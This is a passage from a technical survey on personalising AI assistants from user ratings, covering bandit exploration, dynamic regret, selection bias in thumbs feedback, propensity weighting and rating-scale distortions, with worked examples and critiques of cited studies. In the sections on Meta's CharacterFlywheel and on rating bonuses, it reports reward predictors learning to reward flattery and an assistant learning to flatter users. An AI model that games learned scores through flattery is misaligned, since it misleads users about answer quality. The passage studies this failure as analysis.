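Low regret also doesn't mean that the system has learned the weights. Li, Liu and colleagues sort users into groups with the same weights. They found that upper-confidence choice explores too little to sort users this way, because it stops varying the outputs once it has found good ones. Their algorithms force extra exploration, which adds regret of order d/(γ²λ) per user, where γ is the smallest distance between the weights of two groups and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average φφᵀ. With ten features in a vector of length at most 1, λ is at most 0.1, so for γ = 0.5 the expression is at least 400, again before constants and logarithms.

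### Following a moving optimum

The engineering systems described earlier face a best output that moves. Notarnicola and colleagues minimise the sum of a known cost V(x; t), which changes with time, and the user's unknown dissatisfaction,

U(x) = ½xᵀPx + qᵀx + r

For a single user, each round has three steps. The system shows x_t and receives a noisy rating of U(x_t). Recursive least squares updates the estimates P̂, q̂ and r̂. The system then moves the output a short way down the estimated slope:

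x_{t+1} = x_t − α[∇V(x_t; t) + P̂x_t + q̂]

where ∇V is the slope of the known cost and α is the step size. In the answer-length example, dissatisfaction is 5(x − 0.4)² − 4.2. Suppose the operator also has a target length p and a cost of (x − p)². With p = 1, the best compromise is x = 0.5. If the assistant has learned the user's curve and is now at x = 0.4, the slope is −1.2, and a step of α = 0.05 takes it to 0.46. Another step takes it to 0.484.

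The rule is greedy. In each round, it takes a small step based on the current estimate, with no bonus for uncertainty and no random choices. It relies on the changing cost to move the outputs and keep them informative.

The proof assumes that V curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction at all times, and that its slope changes smoothly. Dissatisfaction must be exactly quadratic, curve upwards in every direction and stay the same over time. Rating errors must average zero and have finite variance. The best output under the current estimate must move by no more than a distance c_x per round, and the slope at that point must change by no more than c_g. If α is small enough, the dynamic regret after T rounds is then, with high probability, at most

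O(1) + O(E_T) + O(T · L(Nc_g² + c_x²) / [2(1 − ρ)²])

Here O(·) omits constant factors, N is the number of users, and L is an upper bound on the curvature of the estimated total cost. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the optimum by ρ, which is below 1.

The constant O(1) accounts for the start, when the estimated dissatisfaction may not be convex. E_T is the sum of the errors in predicted dissatisfaction. If those errors shrink as 1/√t, their sum grows as √T. The last term is the regret from lagging behind the moving optimum, and it grows in proportion to T. When we divide by T, the first term shrinks as 1/T and the second as 1/√T, but the last does not shrink, so the average regret stays bounded but need not vanish.

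The tracking cost is easy to derive for one user. Each step leaves a share ρ of the old gap, and then the optimum moves by up to c_x:

new gap ≤ ρ · (old gap) + c_x

Repeating this gives a gap of at most c_x/(1 − ρ). Since the loss is at most L/2 times the squared gap, the long-run average regret is at most (L/2)[c_x/(1 − ρ)]². The term with c_g comes from communication between several users and drops out. In the example, the total curvature is 12. If the operator's target moves by 0.06 per round, the optimum moves by 0.01. With α = 0.05, ρ is 0.4 and the average regret is at most 0.002 stars. With α = 0.01, ρ is 0.88 and the bound rises to 0.04 stars.

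Notarnicola and colleagues conclude that the average regret is bounded and "possibly vanishing". For it to vanish, the optimum would have to stop moving, but then the outputs would settle at one point. The learning term's 1/√t rate is guaranteed only if the outputs keep varying, so eliminating the regret from tracking the optimum would also remove that guarantee. An assistant whose cost function doesn't change would need to deliberately try different outputs, which the algorithm does not do.

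The start-up constant also matters more for a person than for a machine. Because the algorithm takes small steps, its early outputs are close together. With twelve ratings spread over lengths 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and noise of 0.9 stars, least squares fits a curve that bends the wrong way 46% of the time, compared with 1% for lengths 0, 0.5 and 1. A system that follows the slope of such a curve moves away from the user's favourite length. The theorem guarantees that this phase ends after a finite number of ratings, but that number depends on quantities the designer doesn't know.

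With several users, the algorithm looks for one value of x that suits them as a group, such as a common speed for a platoon of cars. Each user's device averages its x with those of its neighbours in a network, then moves x in the opposite direction to its running estimate of the network's average slope. The single-user version fits an AI assistant better, because an assistant can give each user a different answer.

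The simulation had 30 agents, each representing one user, and three-dimensional outputs. Each user's dissatisfaction was the squared distance from a random favourite point, and each known cost was the squared distance from a target that moved back and forth. The average regret fell to a constant level, as the theorem predicts. However, every user gave a rating at each of a million iterations, which is more than 20,000 times the average number of ratings from a PRISM participant. Each target took about 630 to 940 iterations to complete one swing, so the variation that makes the outputs informative would itself take hundreds of ratings to appear. The simulation therefore supports the long-run theory, but it provides no evidence that the method works with the number of ratings a person would give.

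### The predecessor explored deliberately

The earlier algorithm by Simonetto and colleagues does explore deliberately. It models the user's satisfaction with a Gaussian process and, at each step, moves the output towards the highest value of

V(x; t) + m(x) + √β_n · s(x)

where V is now a known benefit instead of a cost, m(x) is the estimated satisfaction after the ratings so far, and s(x) is its margin of error. The algorithm keeps separate counts of steps and ratings. If the user doesn't respond, it leaves the model unchanged and continues to adjust the output as V changes. An alternative method estimates the slope directly from successive ratings, and it would need a rating at every step. That method is also very sensitive to noise. With noise of 0.9 stars and two lengths 0.1 apart, the estimated slope has a typical error of 12.7 stars per unit of length, while the true slope in the example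 is never steeper than 6.

The multiplier √β_n grows with the number of ratings n so that the margins hold at all times with high probability. With the settings from Simonetto and colleagues' simulation, it is 3.3 for the first rating and 6.2 for the thirtieth. The user in the earlier example gave five stars to an answer of length 0.4, and the average user's utility is 3.5 at every length. With a multiplier of 3.3 and no other penalties, the score is highest at lengths of about 0.14 and 0.66. The bonus is so large that the assistant would move away from the only length the user is known to like.

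The same example also shows a weakness in the proof. To save computation, the algorithm may take only one step up the slope in each round, and the proof assumes that each step closes a fixed share of the gap to the highest score. But after the first rating, the score has a dip at 0.4 with a peak on either side. The slope is zero at the bottom of the dip, so a step from there leaves the length unchanged and closes none of the gap. Simonetto and colleagues note that the assumption held in their simulation. For one or two features, an assistant can avoid the problem by calculating the score at every point on a grid.

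This method's regret bound has a learning term that grows slightly faster than √T and a drift term proportional to T. If V stops changing, the drift term disappears and the average regret falls to zero as T grows. The bound on the learning term still holds in that case because the bonus keeps the system trying uncertain outputs. This is the method's main advantage over the later gradient method, whose learning depends on changes in V.

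Simonetto and colleagues simulated a platoon with two following cars, whose riders rated the distance to the car ahead. The regret, averaged over 25 runs, approached zero with a fixed engineering target and levelled off with a moving one. Learning was slower when the riders gave feedback only at every fourth step. With a moving target, the method had a lower average regret than a method that used a slightly wrong average-user model and methods that estimated slopes from two or four successive ratings. The riders were mathematical functions drawn from the same kind of Gaussian process that the algorithm assumed, so the simulation did not test the method on riders with differently shaped preferences.

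### Averages after adaptive choice

Every rule in this section except a fixed schedule of trials uses earlier ratings to choose outputs. This biases simple averages, as in the earlier example of a single long answer, and it can bias the averages for every output at once. Suppose two outputs each get 2 or 4 stars with equal probability, so each has a true mean of 3. The assistant shows each once, then repeats the one with the better rating, choosing at random if they tie. The table gives the expected final average for the first output.

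| First ratings (first output, second output) | Chance that the first output is repeated | Expected average for the first output |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 50% | 3.75 |
| 4, 2 | 100% | 3.5 |
| 2, 4 | 0% | 2 |
| 2, 2 | 50% | 2.25 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the expected average is 2.875, and by symmetry it is the same for the second output. An unlucky first rating often remains the only one, while after a lucky first rating, a second usually brings the average back towards 3.

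The average rating of whichever output looks better at the end is biased upward, with an expected value of 3.375, because the assistant picks the output using the same noisy ratings. A system that reports this average would therefore overstate how much the user likes the chosen output, even though it underestimates each individual output on average.

One correction is to estimate utilities only from ratings whose collection did not depend on earlier ratings. In the example, the first rating of each output has an expected value of exactly 3, but using only first ratings discards the third rating. An assistant could choose a share of its outputs by a schedule fixed in advance, estimate the weights only from the ratings of those outputs, and use all ratings to choose the rest.

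Another correction requires the assistant to choose at random with known probabilities. Suppose it repeats the better-rated output with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The estimate for a given output is the third rating divided by the probability of showing that output, or zero if the assistant showed the other one. Its expected value is again exactly 3, but its typical error is 4.1 stars, against 1 star for an ordinary rating. Subtracting a guess of 3 from the rating before dividing and adding it back afterwards reduces the error to 1.6 stars and introduces no bias, even if the guess is wrong. The assistant has to record the probabilities when it chooses. Greedy and upper-confidence rules don't provide usable probabilities, since they give the chosen output a probability of 1 and every other output 0.

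A Bayesian estimate needs no adjustment for the choice rule. The rule depends only on ratings already in the data, so its probabilities multiply the likelihood by a factor that doesn't involve θ and cancels out. The estimate is right on average across users if the prior describes them correctly, though for a particular user it is still biased towards the starting guess. OFUL doesn't remove this bias, but its ellipsoid is wide enough to allow for it.

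### Online learning with language models

Recent systems apply these rules to choices among a few skills, personas or models, where each option can have its own weights. Poon, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution*, use LinUCB to decide which language model should answer a prompt. The user rates each response 1 if satisfied and 0 if not, and after a 0 the system adds the failed response to the prompt and chooses again, up to H times per request. For K models with d weights each, they give a regret of order √(KdTH) over T requests, a factor of √d smaller than the argument above would give for LinUCB. They measure regret only against the best model for the current prompt, so it leaves out how a poor response affects later prompts. On benchmarks, they report better accuracy for the cost than existing selection methods.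 The system learns one set of weights per model from a stream of requests, so it adapts to its users in general rather than to any single person.

*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) describes a system that helps a personal agent choose among skills that do the same job, such as six ways to order a coffee. The system keeps separate statistics for each user and learns from whether the user accepts the choice. A remote language model identifies the type of task and checks whether the user has named a skill. If not, a small program on the user's device chooses one, using either LinUCB or a table of success rates.

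Choosing greedily from the table can lead to incomplete learning. The table gives untried skills a success rate of zero, so once one skill has succeeded, the program never tries a new one by itself. Suppose a user wants skill A for 30% of requests and skill B for 60%. If A succeeds before the program has tried B, A's rate settles near 0.3 and B's stays at zero until the user asks for B by name. LinUCB gives B a bonus and will try it if the bonus is large enough. Gan and colleagues prove that their design eventually outperforms the language model alone if the local statistics converge to the user's true preferences. They state that the statistics converge automatically when preferences are stable and feedback is clean, but greedy choice from the table doesn't ensure this. In a simulated environment, their approach had the lowest regret and the highest accuracy of nine agents, including some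 that stored the user's history in the prompt.

Other systems show two answers and ask which is better. In *T-POP*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate both answers token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). For the first answer, the system picks the tokens that score highest under its current estimate of the user's taste. For the second, it adds a bonus for uncertainty. The user has to read two answers, but one is always chosen without this bonus, which limits the harm from exploration. Qu and colleagues cite a regret bound of order √T times an effective number of dimensions and conclude that the estimate converges to the user's true preference, but low regret does not imply this, as with the grouping of users. They report steady improvement with more feedback for four tastes, such as a preference for concise or uplifting answers. However, GPT-4o simulated the users and also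 judged some of the results, so the evaluation may favour answers that suit GPT-4o.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests a tutor with six teaching styles on sessions of 24 questions. Each student has seven weights, one for each style and one for how closely the student's preferences follow an automatic rating of which style suits the question. With d = 7 weights and T = 24 rounds, d√T is about 34, which is more than the number of rounds, so the worst-case regret bound guarantees nothing about a single session. The algorithm instead learns the distribution of tastes from earlier students and uses it as the prior for the next student.

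On students and topics not used during development, the algorithm removed between 44% and 48% of the avoidable regret of showing random pairs of styles. This is a little over half of what the best fixed weights for each student would have achieved with hindsight. The reduction reflects both what the algorithm learned about students in general and what it learned about each one, so it doesn't measure personalisation alone. A language model simulated the students. When two of the researchers judged 204 pairs on behalf of the described students, the model's choices matched theirs 74% and 73% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time.

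*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) presents a system that helps a user find one language model to keep using. CUPID compares the responses of two models at a time and estimates each model's utility with a Gaussian process, so each choice also provides information about similar models. Because users may not know what they value, it maintains probabilities for several hidden objectives and averages the upper-confidence scores over them. Users can add a remark such as "I need a cheap model", which raises the scores of the models that fit it. They also set limits on the cost and the number of comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues tested CUPID with people and in simulations, and report that it found well-matched models at lower cost. Since the user may keep the chosen model for months, its quality matters more than regret during the search, and a designer can allow more exploration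 than when choosing everyday answers.

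## Correcting for ratings that were never given

An assistant that picks answers at random can record the probability of each choice and use it to correct its average ratings. It can't record the probability that a user will rate an answer, so any correction for missing ratings depends on an assumption about why users leave answers unrated.

### Missing at random and not at random

Let y be the rating that a user would give an answer if asked, and let r = 1 if the user does rate it. Ratings are missing at random if

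P(r = 1 | x, y) = P(r = 1 | x)

Ratings are missing at random if, among answers with the same recorded features x, the user is equally likely to rate the good ones and the bad ones. If the chance of a rating still depends on how good the answer is (y), the ratings are missing not at random.

Ratings can be missing at random even if the user rates some kinds of answer far more often than others. Suppose the user rates half of all short answers and a tenth of all long ones, however good they are. The noise averages to zero at every length, so least squares with the right formula needs no correction. The average rating needs correcting because it mostly reflects short answers. A fit with the wrong formula also needs correcting because it will be most accurate at the lengths the user rates most.

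Ratings missing not at random distort the estimated utility curve. Suppose the user in the answer-length example rates an answer only if it seems worth more than 3.5 stars at that moment, where the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.9 stars and ratings aren't rounded. The received ratings average 4.5 stars at the best length and 3.9 for the longest answers, while the true utilities are 4.2 and 2.4. The curve still peaks at length 0.4, but the gap between best and worst shrinks from 1.8 stars to 0.6. If the assistant subtracts one star per unit of length to account for the operator's costs, it would choose length 0.2 instead of 0.3, because the flattened curve understates how much the user loses from a shorter answer.

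### What forty thumbs can determine

Suppose that 1,000 answers draw 10 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. Let q be the share of answers that satisfied the user, a the chance that a satisfied user clicks, and b the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks. Then, on average,

1,000 · q · a = 10

1,000 · (1 − q) · b = 30

These are two equations with three unknowns. Dividing one by the other gives q/(1 − q) = (b/a)/3, so the share of good answers depends entirely on the ratio b/a, which we can't work out from the counts.

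| b/a | Share of good answers | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 25% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 50% | 2% | 6% |
| 12 | 80% | 1.25% | 15% |

Every row predicts the same 10 and 30 thumbs, so no test of fit can distinguish them. A hundred times as much data would make the estimates in each row more precise but would not rule out any of the four. Without an assumption about b/a, the counts show only that between 1% and 97% of the answers were good. A similar problem arises when the outputs vary too little to satisfy the rank condition, but more varied outputs would not solve this one.

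The thumbs can still show which answers the user likes better. At any length x, selection divides the odds of a thumb up among rated answers by b/a, which subtracts ln(b/a) from the exponent in the logistic model for thumbs. If b/a is 12, the earlier expression −0.2 + 8x − 10x² becomes −2.7 + 8x − 10x². Only the constant is wrong, so the peak is still at 0.4.

This requires b/a to be the same at every length. Suppose instead that long bad answers are more annoying, so b/a rises steadily on a logarithmic scale and is 2.7 times as high for the longest answers as for the shortest. The apparent peak then moves to 0.35. A system can therefore tolerate a good deal of selection if it only has to find the best length, but not if it has to report how satisfied the user is.

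### Weighting by the chance of a rating

Inverse-propensity weighting divides each rating by its probability, as in the earlier correction for adaptively chosen outputs. Here the probability is the propensity p, the chance that the user rates a given answer. The estimate of the average rating over N answers is

(1/N) × the sum of y/p over the rated answers

The estimate is unbiased if the propensities are correct and all above zero. If the user never rates answers they consider worth fewer than four stars, weighting cannot recover the missing ratings.

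The method comes from survey sampling. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied it to recommender systems, comparing a recommendation to a medical treatment whose outcome we see only for the patients who receive it. In the paper's simulation, an uncorrected average made the worse of two sets of predictions look better. The first set predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the second predicted five stars for the same number of four-star films. Across all films, the first set's average error was 0.102 stars and the second's was 0.026. But the simulated users were 64 times more likely to rate a four-star film than a one-star film, so across the rated films the average errors were 0.011 and 0.173 stars. Weighting the ratings recovered the true averages.

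They also tested the method on real ratings. Yahoo had over 300,000 ratings of songs that 15,400 users had chosen themselves, and had asked 5,400 of those users to rate ten random songs each. Weighting the self-selected ratings during training reduced the typical error on the random songs from 1.38 points to 0.99. In a simulated coat shop, where 290 people each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones, the error fell only from 1.10 to 1.05.

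The two tests obtained their propensities differently. For the coats, Schnabel and colleagues predicted the chance of a rating from features such as the person's age and the type of coat, which assumes that ratings are missing at random. For the songs, they let the chance depend on the rating itself, using Bayes' rule:

P(rated | y) = P(y | rated) · P(rated) / P(y)

The two terms in the numerator can be estimated from the self-selected data. The denominator, which is how common each rating would be if users rated everything, has to be estimated from a random sample. Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5% of the random ratings for this, about 2,700. In the thumbs example, if a random sample showed that 80% of answers were good, the estimated propensity for satisfied users would be 0.25 × 0.04/0.8, or 1.25%. The sample alone would be enough to estimate average quality, but the system could reuse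 the propensities to correct the thumbs for particular topics or users, provided that their response rates are similar.

Small propensities make the estimate noisy. For example, suppose the user would give 100 answers of length 0.8 a mean rating of 3.4: 20 ratings of two stars, 30 of three, 40 of four and 10 of five. The user rates answers worth four or five stars with probability 0.5 and the rest with probability 0.1, and the system knows these probabilities. It receives about 30 ratings. The table shows the errors caused by chance in which answers the user rates.

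| Estimate of the mean | Bias | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 0.53 stars | 0.12 stars |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0 | 0.64 stars |
| The same, divided by the sum of the weights | close to 0 | 0.21 stars |
| Doubly robust, with a guess of 3 stars | 0 | 0.16 stars |

Plain weighting removes the bias but has a larger total error than no correction. The third row is the self-normalised version, which divides by the sum of the weights 1/p instead of by N. This adds a small bias but greatly reduces the noise. With 10 answers instead of 100, the random error of plain weighting would rise to 2 stars.

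Weighting also reduces the information available for estimating θ. Of the 30 ratings, about 25 have a weight of 2 and five have a weight of 10, which makes them about as informative as 17 equally weighted ratings. By the σ²d/t rule, the typical error of a three-weight formula with noise of 0.9 stars rises from 0.28 stars to about 0.38. A single user's 30 ratings are also far too few to estimate their propensities, so the system has to estimate them from other users' data, even though one person may click only when annoyed and another only when delighted.

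### Adding predictions to the weights

Doubly robust estimation, the last row of the table, combines the weights with a prediction ŷ for every answer, rated or not. The estimate is the average over all N answers of

ŷ + r(y − ŷ)/p̂

where p̂ is the estimated propensity. The second term corrects the prediction. The prediction reduces the noise in the same way as the guess that the earlier correction subtracted before dividing.

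For an answer with true propensity p, the expected error of this expression is

(1 − p/p̂)(ŷ − y)

The doubly robust estimator has no error on average if either the propensity or the prediction is right. If both are wrong, their errors multiply. Suppose the prediction is half a star too high and the true propensity is 10%. With an estimated propensity of 20%, the corrected rating is still 0.25 stars too high on average. With an estimate of 2%, it is 2 stars too low.

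Li, Zheng and Wu (2022) showed in *StableDR* that this error and the variance can grow without limit as estimated propensities approach zero. Their final estimate is instead a weighted average of observed values, with weights that add up to one. They choose the propensities so that the weighted average of predicted errors over the rated items equals the plain average over all items. The estimate remains doubly robust and stays within the range of the observed values. They report better predictions than earlier methods on two real datasets. The limit guards against absurd estimates, but on a five-star scale it still allows an error of up to four stars.

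Double robustness does not protect against bias when ratings are missing not at random. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) note in *Comment* that the standard setting for these methods assumes data missing at random. The propensity in StableDR likewise depends only on recorded features. In the thumbs example, a system without features would predict 25% satisfaction and a 4% propensity for every answer. The correction term would then be zero and the doubly robust estimate would be 25%, even if 80% of the answers were good. The prediction comes from the self-selected thumbs, so both parts of the estimate contain the same selection bias.

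### Averaging within topics

Post-stratification sorts the answers into groups, estimates the average in each group from its rated answers, and weights each average by the number of answers in the group. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 answers were about code and received 4 thumbs up and 26 down, while the other 800 were casual conversation and received 6 up and 4 down. The estimated share of good answers is then 13% for code and 60% for conversation. The weighted average is 51%, about twice the original 25%, because code received three quarters of the thumbs but made up only a fifth of the answers.

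The method assumes that ratings are missing at random within each group. If dissatisfied users are instead three times as likely as satisfied users to rate an answer in both topics, the true shares are 32% and 82%, and the overall share is 72%. Smaller groups make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer ratings in each. Here the conversational answers have only ten ratings, so the combined estimate is typically off by about 12 percentage points from sampling error alone.

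*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) extends this method to thumbs that are missing not at random. Its model gives every topic its own q, a and b, and estimates them together, so that estimates for topics with few thumbs also draw on data from the other topics. Each topic still has two equations and three unknowns, so the model places priors on the response rates, centred on a = 7% and b/a = 2.5. One standard deviation is a factor of 1.6 for a and 1.8 for the ratio.

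They tested the model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of model responses that GPT-4 had scored. They counted the 62.5% of responses that scored 7 or more out of 10 as good. They sorted prompts into 18 topics and dropped almost half of the responses because their prompts fitted none. They then simulated which responses got a thumb, drawing b/a for each topic at random between 1 and a maximum. The table gives the error in the estimated share of good responses, in percentage points.

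| Maximum b/a | Plain average | Topic weighting | Model with weak priors | Model with informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

With informed priors, the error stayed between 4 and 13 points throughout. In the main setting, where the maximum ratio was 10, the four models without such priors were off by 22 to 33 points. The abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the results table gives 2.5 to 43. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the informed model was the least accurate of the four methods in the table because its priors assumed a selection effect that did not exist.

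The way Morandi and Viswanathan set the priors limits what this test can show. The simulator drew the response rate of satisfied users uniformly from 2% to 12%. The prior is centred on 7%, exactly the mean of that range, and they write that they calibrated this centre on a historical window for the simulator. The model also has the same structure as the simulator, in which only the topic and the user's satisfaction affect the chance that the user gives a rating.

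A rough calculation for the main setting, ignoring differences between topics, shows how much the priors contributed. About 4.4% of responses received a thumbs up. Dividing this by 7%, the prior for how often satisfied users click thumbs up, gives an estimate of 62% good responses, almost exactly the true share. Using the prior ratio of 2.5 instead gives 47%. The full model's estimate was 54.8%, about halfway between the two. If satisfied users had clicked at a very different rate from the prior, the same model would have been much less accurate.

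For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting a to twice the observed rate of thumbs up, and b/a to the number of thumbs down per thumb up. Both shortcuts assume that half of the answers are good. Substituting them into the two equations therefore gives q = 50% whatever the counts, which is the third row of the table in the thumbs example. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the priors are wide enough to allow for the error if the true share of good answers is between 30% and 70%, a range they consider wider than reasonable for a commercial product. But in the deployment they cite to motivate the work, an estimated 83% of answers were good, compared with 34% in its feedback.

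They also repeated the main test with 50 random draws of the response rates, and the model's 95% interval contained the true value every time. The interval was typically 40 points wide, and all 50 draws came from the distribution that matched the prior. Responses got a thumbs rating 16.7% of the time, compared with their estimate of 0.5% to 5% in production.

Their most useful result for a designer may be that they could not identify the better model from predictive fit. The informed model and one that assumed equal response rates within each topic predicted held-out thumb counts almost equally well, but their errors in estimating the share of good responses were 8 and 26 points, respectively. As in the thumbs example, choosing between them requires evidence other than the thumbs.

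### Copies, clicks and silence

Users who never rate responses may still copy or share them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train a reward model on such actions. Copying a response suggests that the user liked it, but a user who doesn't copy it may have liked it too. Their method, ImplicitRM, sorts responses into four hidden groups by whether the user liked the response and whether the user was inclined to act on a liked response.

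| Group | User liked the response | User was inclined to act | System sees a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | yes | yes | yes |
| Negative and active | no | yes | no |
| Positive and passive | yes | no | no |
| Negative and passive | no | no | no |

One network estimates the probability that the user likes a response, and another estimates the probability that the user is inclined to act. Suppose these estimates are 80% and 30%. The probability that the user copies the response is then 24%. If the user doesn't copy it, the three remaining groups have probabilities in proportion to 0.06, 0.56 and 0.14, in the order of the table, so there is still a 74% chance that the user liked it. ImplicitRM trains the preference network on this 74% instead of treating the response as a failure, then recalculates the group probabilities and repeats.

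Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. This condition is hard to meet because calculating those probabilities requires the user's preferences, which the method is supposed to find. The copies determine only the product of the two estimates. For example, a response has a 24% chance of being copied if 80% of users like it and 30% of those copy it, or if 30% like it and 80% of those copy it. Without further restrictions on the two networks, the individual estimates depend on the networks' design and starting values.

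The tests used three public datasets in which people or models had already judged the responses. ImplicitRM explained the largest share of the variance in the true labels on all three. On HelpSteer, a set of responses rated for helpfulness, it explained 31%, against 28% for the best of 14 other correction methods and 12% for a model that treated every uncopied response as bad. The corresponding figures were 52%, 48% and 15% on UltraFeedback, and 79%, 75% and 55% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. ImplicitRM had the lowest average absolute error only on PKU-SafeRLHF. On the other two datasets, SelectMix, a method for training with noisy labels, had a lower error.

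Wang and colleagues also disabled parts of the method in turn. On the safety data, the explained variance fell from 79% to 65% when they froze the estimate of how inclined users are to act, and to 68% when they ruled out users who like a response without copying it. Both parts therefore helped, at least with simulated users. The researchers simulated copying by giving each response a chance of feedback that depended on its true label and drawing the copies at random, so every copied response had a good label. Real users sometimes copy a bad answer, for instance to correct it or complain about it. Wang and colleagues leave noisy positive feedback, such as misclicks, to later work.

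### When people click

Real thumb ratings follow patterns that neither simulator included. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation. In a small study, these two predictions agreed well with a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, but Meta judged them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to raise its score.

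One reason was the timing of thumbs. Users often gave no thumb to an early clarifying question and rated the concrete answer at the end, so the trained predictor scored wordy answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to click when a conversation was ending, where thanks and good wishes are common, and the predictor learned to reward flattery. This timing would also directly bias an assistant's estimate of one user's preferred answer length. Because final answers are longer than clarifying questions, the thumbs up would cluster on long messages even if the user valued the questions just as much.

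The proportion of positive reactions also differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could therefore score well by detecting the type of conversation rather than the quality of the response. The predictors also gave too much weight to signs of satisfaction earlier in the conversation. Nie and colleagues don't report the size of any of these effects. Their product is for entertainment, so the patterns may differ for a work assistant.

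Recording more features could reduce some of these problems. If the chance that a user rates a message depends on its position in the conversation but, at a given position, not on its quality, then ratings are missing at random once position is included as a feature. The system could also compare responses only within the same type of use. Neither step helps if satisfied users leave a rating at the end of a conversation while dissatisfied users close the app.

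Meta still used the predictions to help rank responses in rejection sampling, which generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the best for later training. Errors in the predictions can do only limited damage there because the ranking chooses among responses that Meta's existing models have written, whereas reinforcement learning can move the model towards responses that exploit those errors.

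Nie and colleagues also cite a failed release, version 12. A reward model scored its responses above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from users, but only 43.7% on internal prompts. After deployment, their measure of engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The reward model was trained on data from annotators, not on thumbs ratings, so the episode shows the danger of optimising any learned score too hard, but not how much of that danger comes from missing ratings.

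### Asking a random sample

A system can avoid most of these assumptions by choosing answers at random and asking the user to rate them. If the user always replies, the ratings are missing at random by design. Even a few such ratings help. In the thumbs example, voluntary thumbs cannot show whether 25% or 80% of the answers are good, however many the system collects. If the system instead asked the user to rate ten random answers and chose 80% when at least six were good, it would be wrong less than 4% of the time in either case.

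*Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that unbiased ratings are expensive and therefore few. It describes methods that train the preference model on a larger set of voluntary ratings, check its predictions against the requested, unbiased ones, and adjust the propensities to reduce the errors. This works best if a simple rule can describe which outputs get rated, because the requested ratings would again be too few to determine a separate propensity for every user and topic.

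The system can choose whom to ask, but it can't make them reply. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) explains that when a random sample has missing replies, the average of the replies estimates the average among people who respond, and the data alone provide no robust estimate for the rest. Suppose the system asks about 100 random answers and gets 40 replies, 32 of them positive. The true share of good answers in the sample could be anywhere from 32%, if none of the other 60 were good, to 92%, if all of them were. With 90 replies, 72 of them positive, the range would be 72% to 82%. The width of the range always equals the share of missing replies, however many answers the system asks about.

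Asking rarely and making it easy to reply can reduce the uncertainty from missing ratings. If users reply to 18 of 20 requests, the missing ratings leave a 10-point range of possible values for the share of good answers, and the typical sampling error is about 9 points if 80% of answers are good. With 40 replies to 100 requests, the sampling error falls to about 6 points, but the range widens to 60 points. The system can also test whether satisfaction affects who replies by making the request more prominent for a random half of the answers. If the more prominent request draws more replies and their average rating is lower, satisfied users were more likely to answer the ordinary request. This assumes that the prominent request doesn't itself annoy users into giving lower ratings.

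## Correcting for how people use the scale, or asking for comparisons

Even users who answer every rating request turn their opinions into numbers differently. One gives four stars to anything acceptable, another saves the fifth star for exceptional answers, and a third adds a star when an answer is flattering. Some of these habits are harmless, but others lead the system to choose the wrong output.

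### Which distortions change the choice

Suppose the user in the answer-length example rates enough answers of every length that the noise averages out. The table shows which length looks best under several distortions, first on the ratings alone and then after the assistant subtracts one star per unit of length for the operator's costs.

| Average rating | Best length on ratings alone | Best length after costs |
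|---|---|---|
| u(x), no distortion | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| u(x) + 0.5, a constant shift | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 + 0.5u(x), a narrower range | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| u(x)²/5, a bend | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| u(x) + x, a bonus for length | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A shift, a stretch or a bend keeps the outputs in the right order as long as better outputs still get higher ratings. A stretch or bend causes trouble only when the system weighs the ratings against something measured in other units, such as the operator's costs. The bonus for length is worse because it changes the order, and so does a bonus for flattery. If the user adds half a star to flattering answers that are otherwise no better, least squares gives flattery a weight of 0.5, and the assistant learns to flatter.

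Ratings alone can't separate such a bonus from a real preference. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* contains patterns that could be either. In a regression on all its scores, participants gave more points to responses that were longer, contained numbered lists or ended with a question. They gave fewer to refusals and to responses that had line breaks or used phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." A closing question, for example, may have helped the participant or merely seemed attentive. Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

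### Pooling users with different scales

For a single user, a constant shift changes only the first weight. It can do more damage when a system combines several users' ratings, for instance to learn shared scoring functions or a prior for new users.

Suppose two users have the same utility curve, but one always rates half a star too low and the other half a star too high. The strict user rates eight answers of length 0.2 and two of length 0.6, while the generous user rates two of length 0.2 and eight of length 0.6. Both lengths are worth 4.0 stars to each user, yet the pooled averages are 3.7 for length 0.2 and 4.3 for length 0.6. The shifts would have cancelled out if each user had rated both lengths equally often, but an assistant that adapts to its users shows them different outputs.

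The usual fix is to give each user i an offset aᵢ:

y = aᵢ + φ(x)ᵀθ + ε

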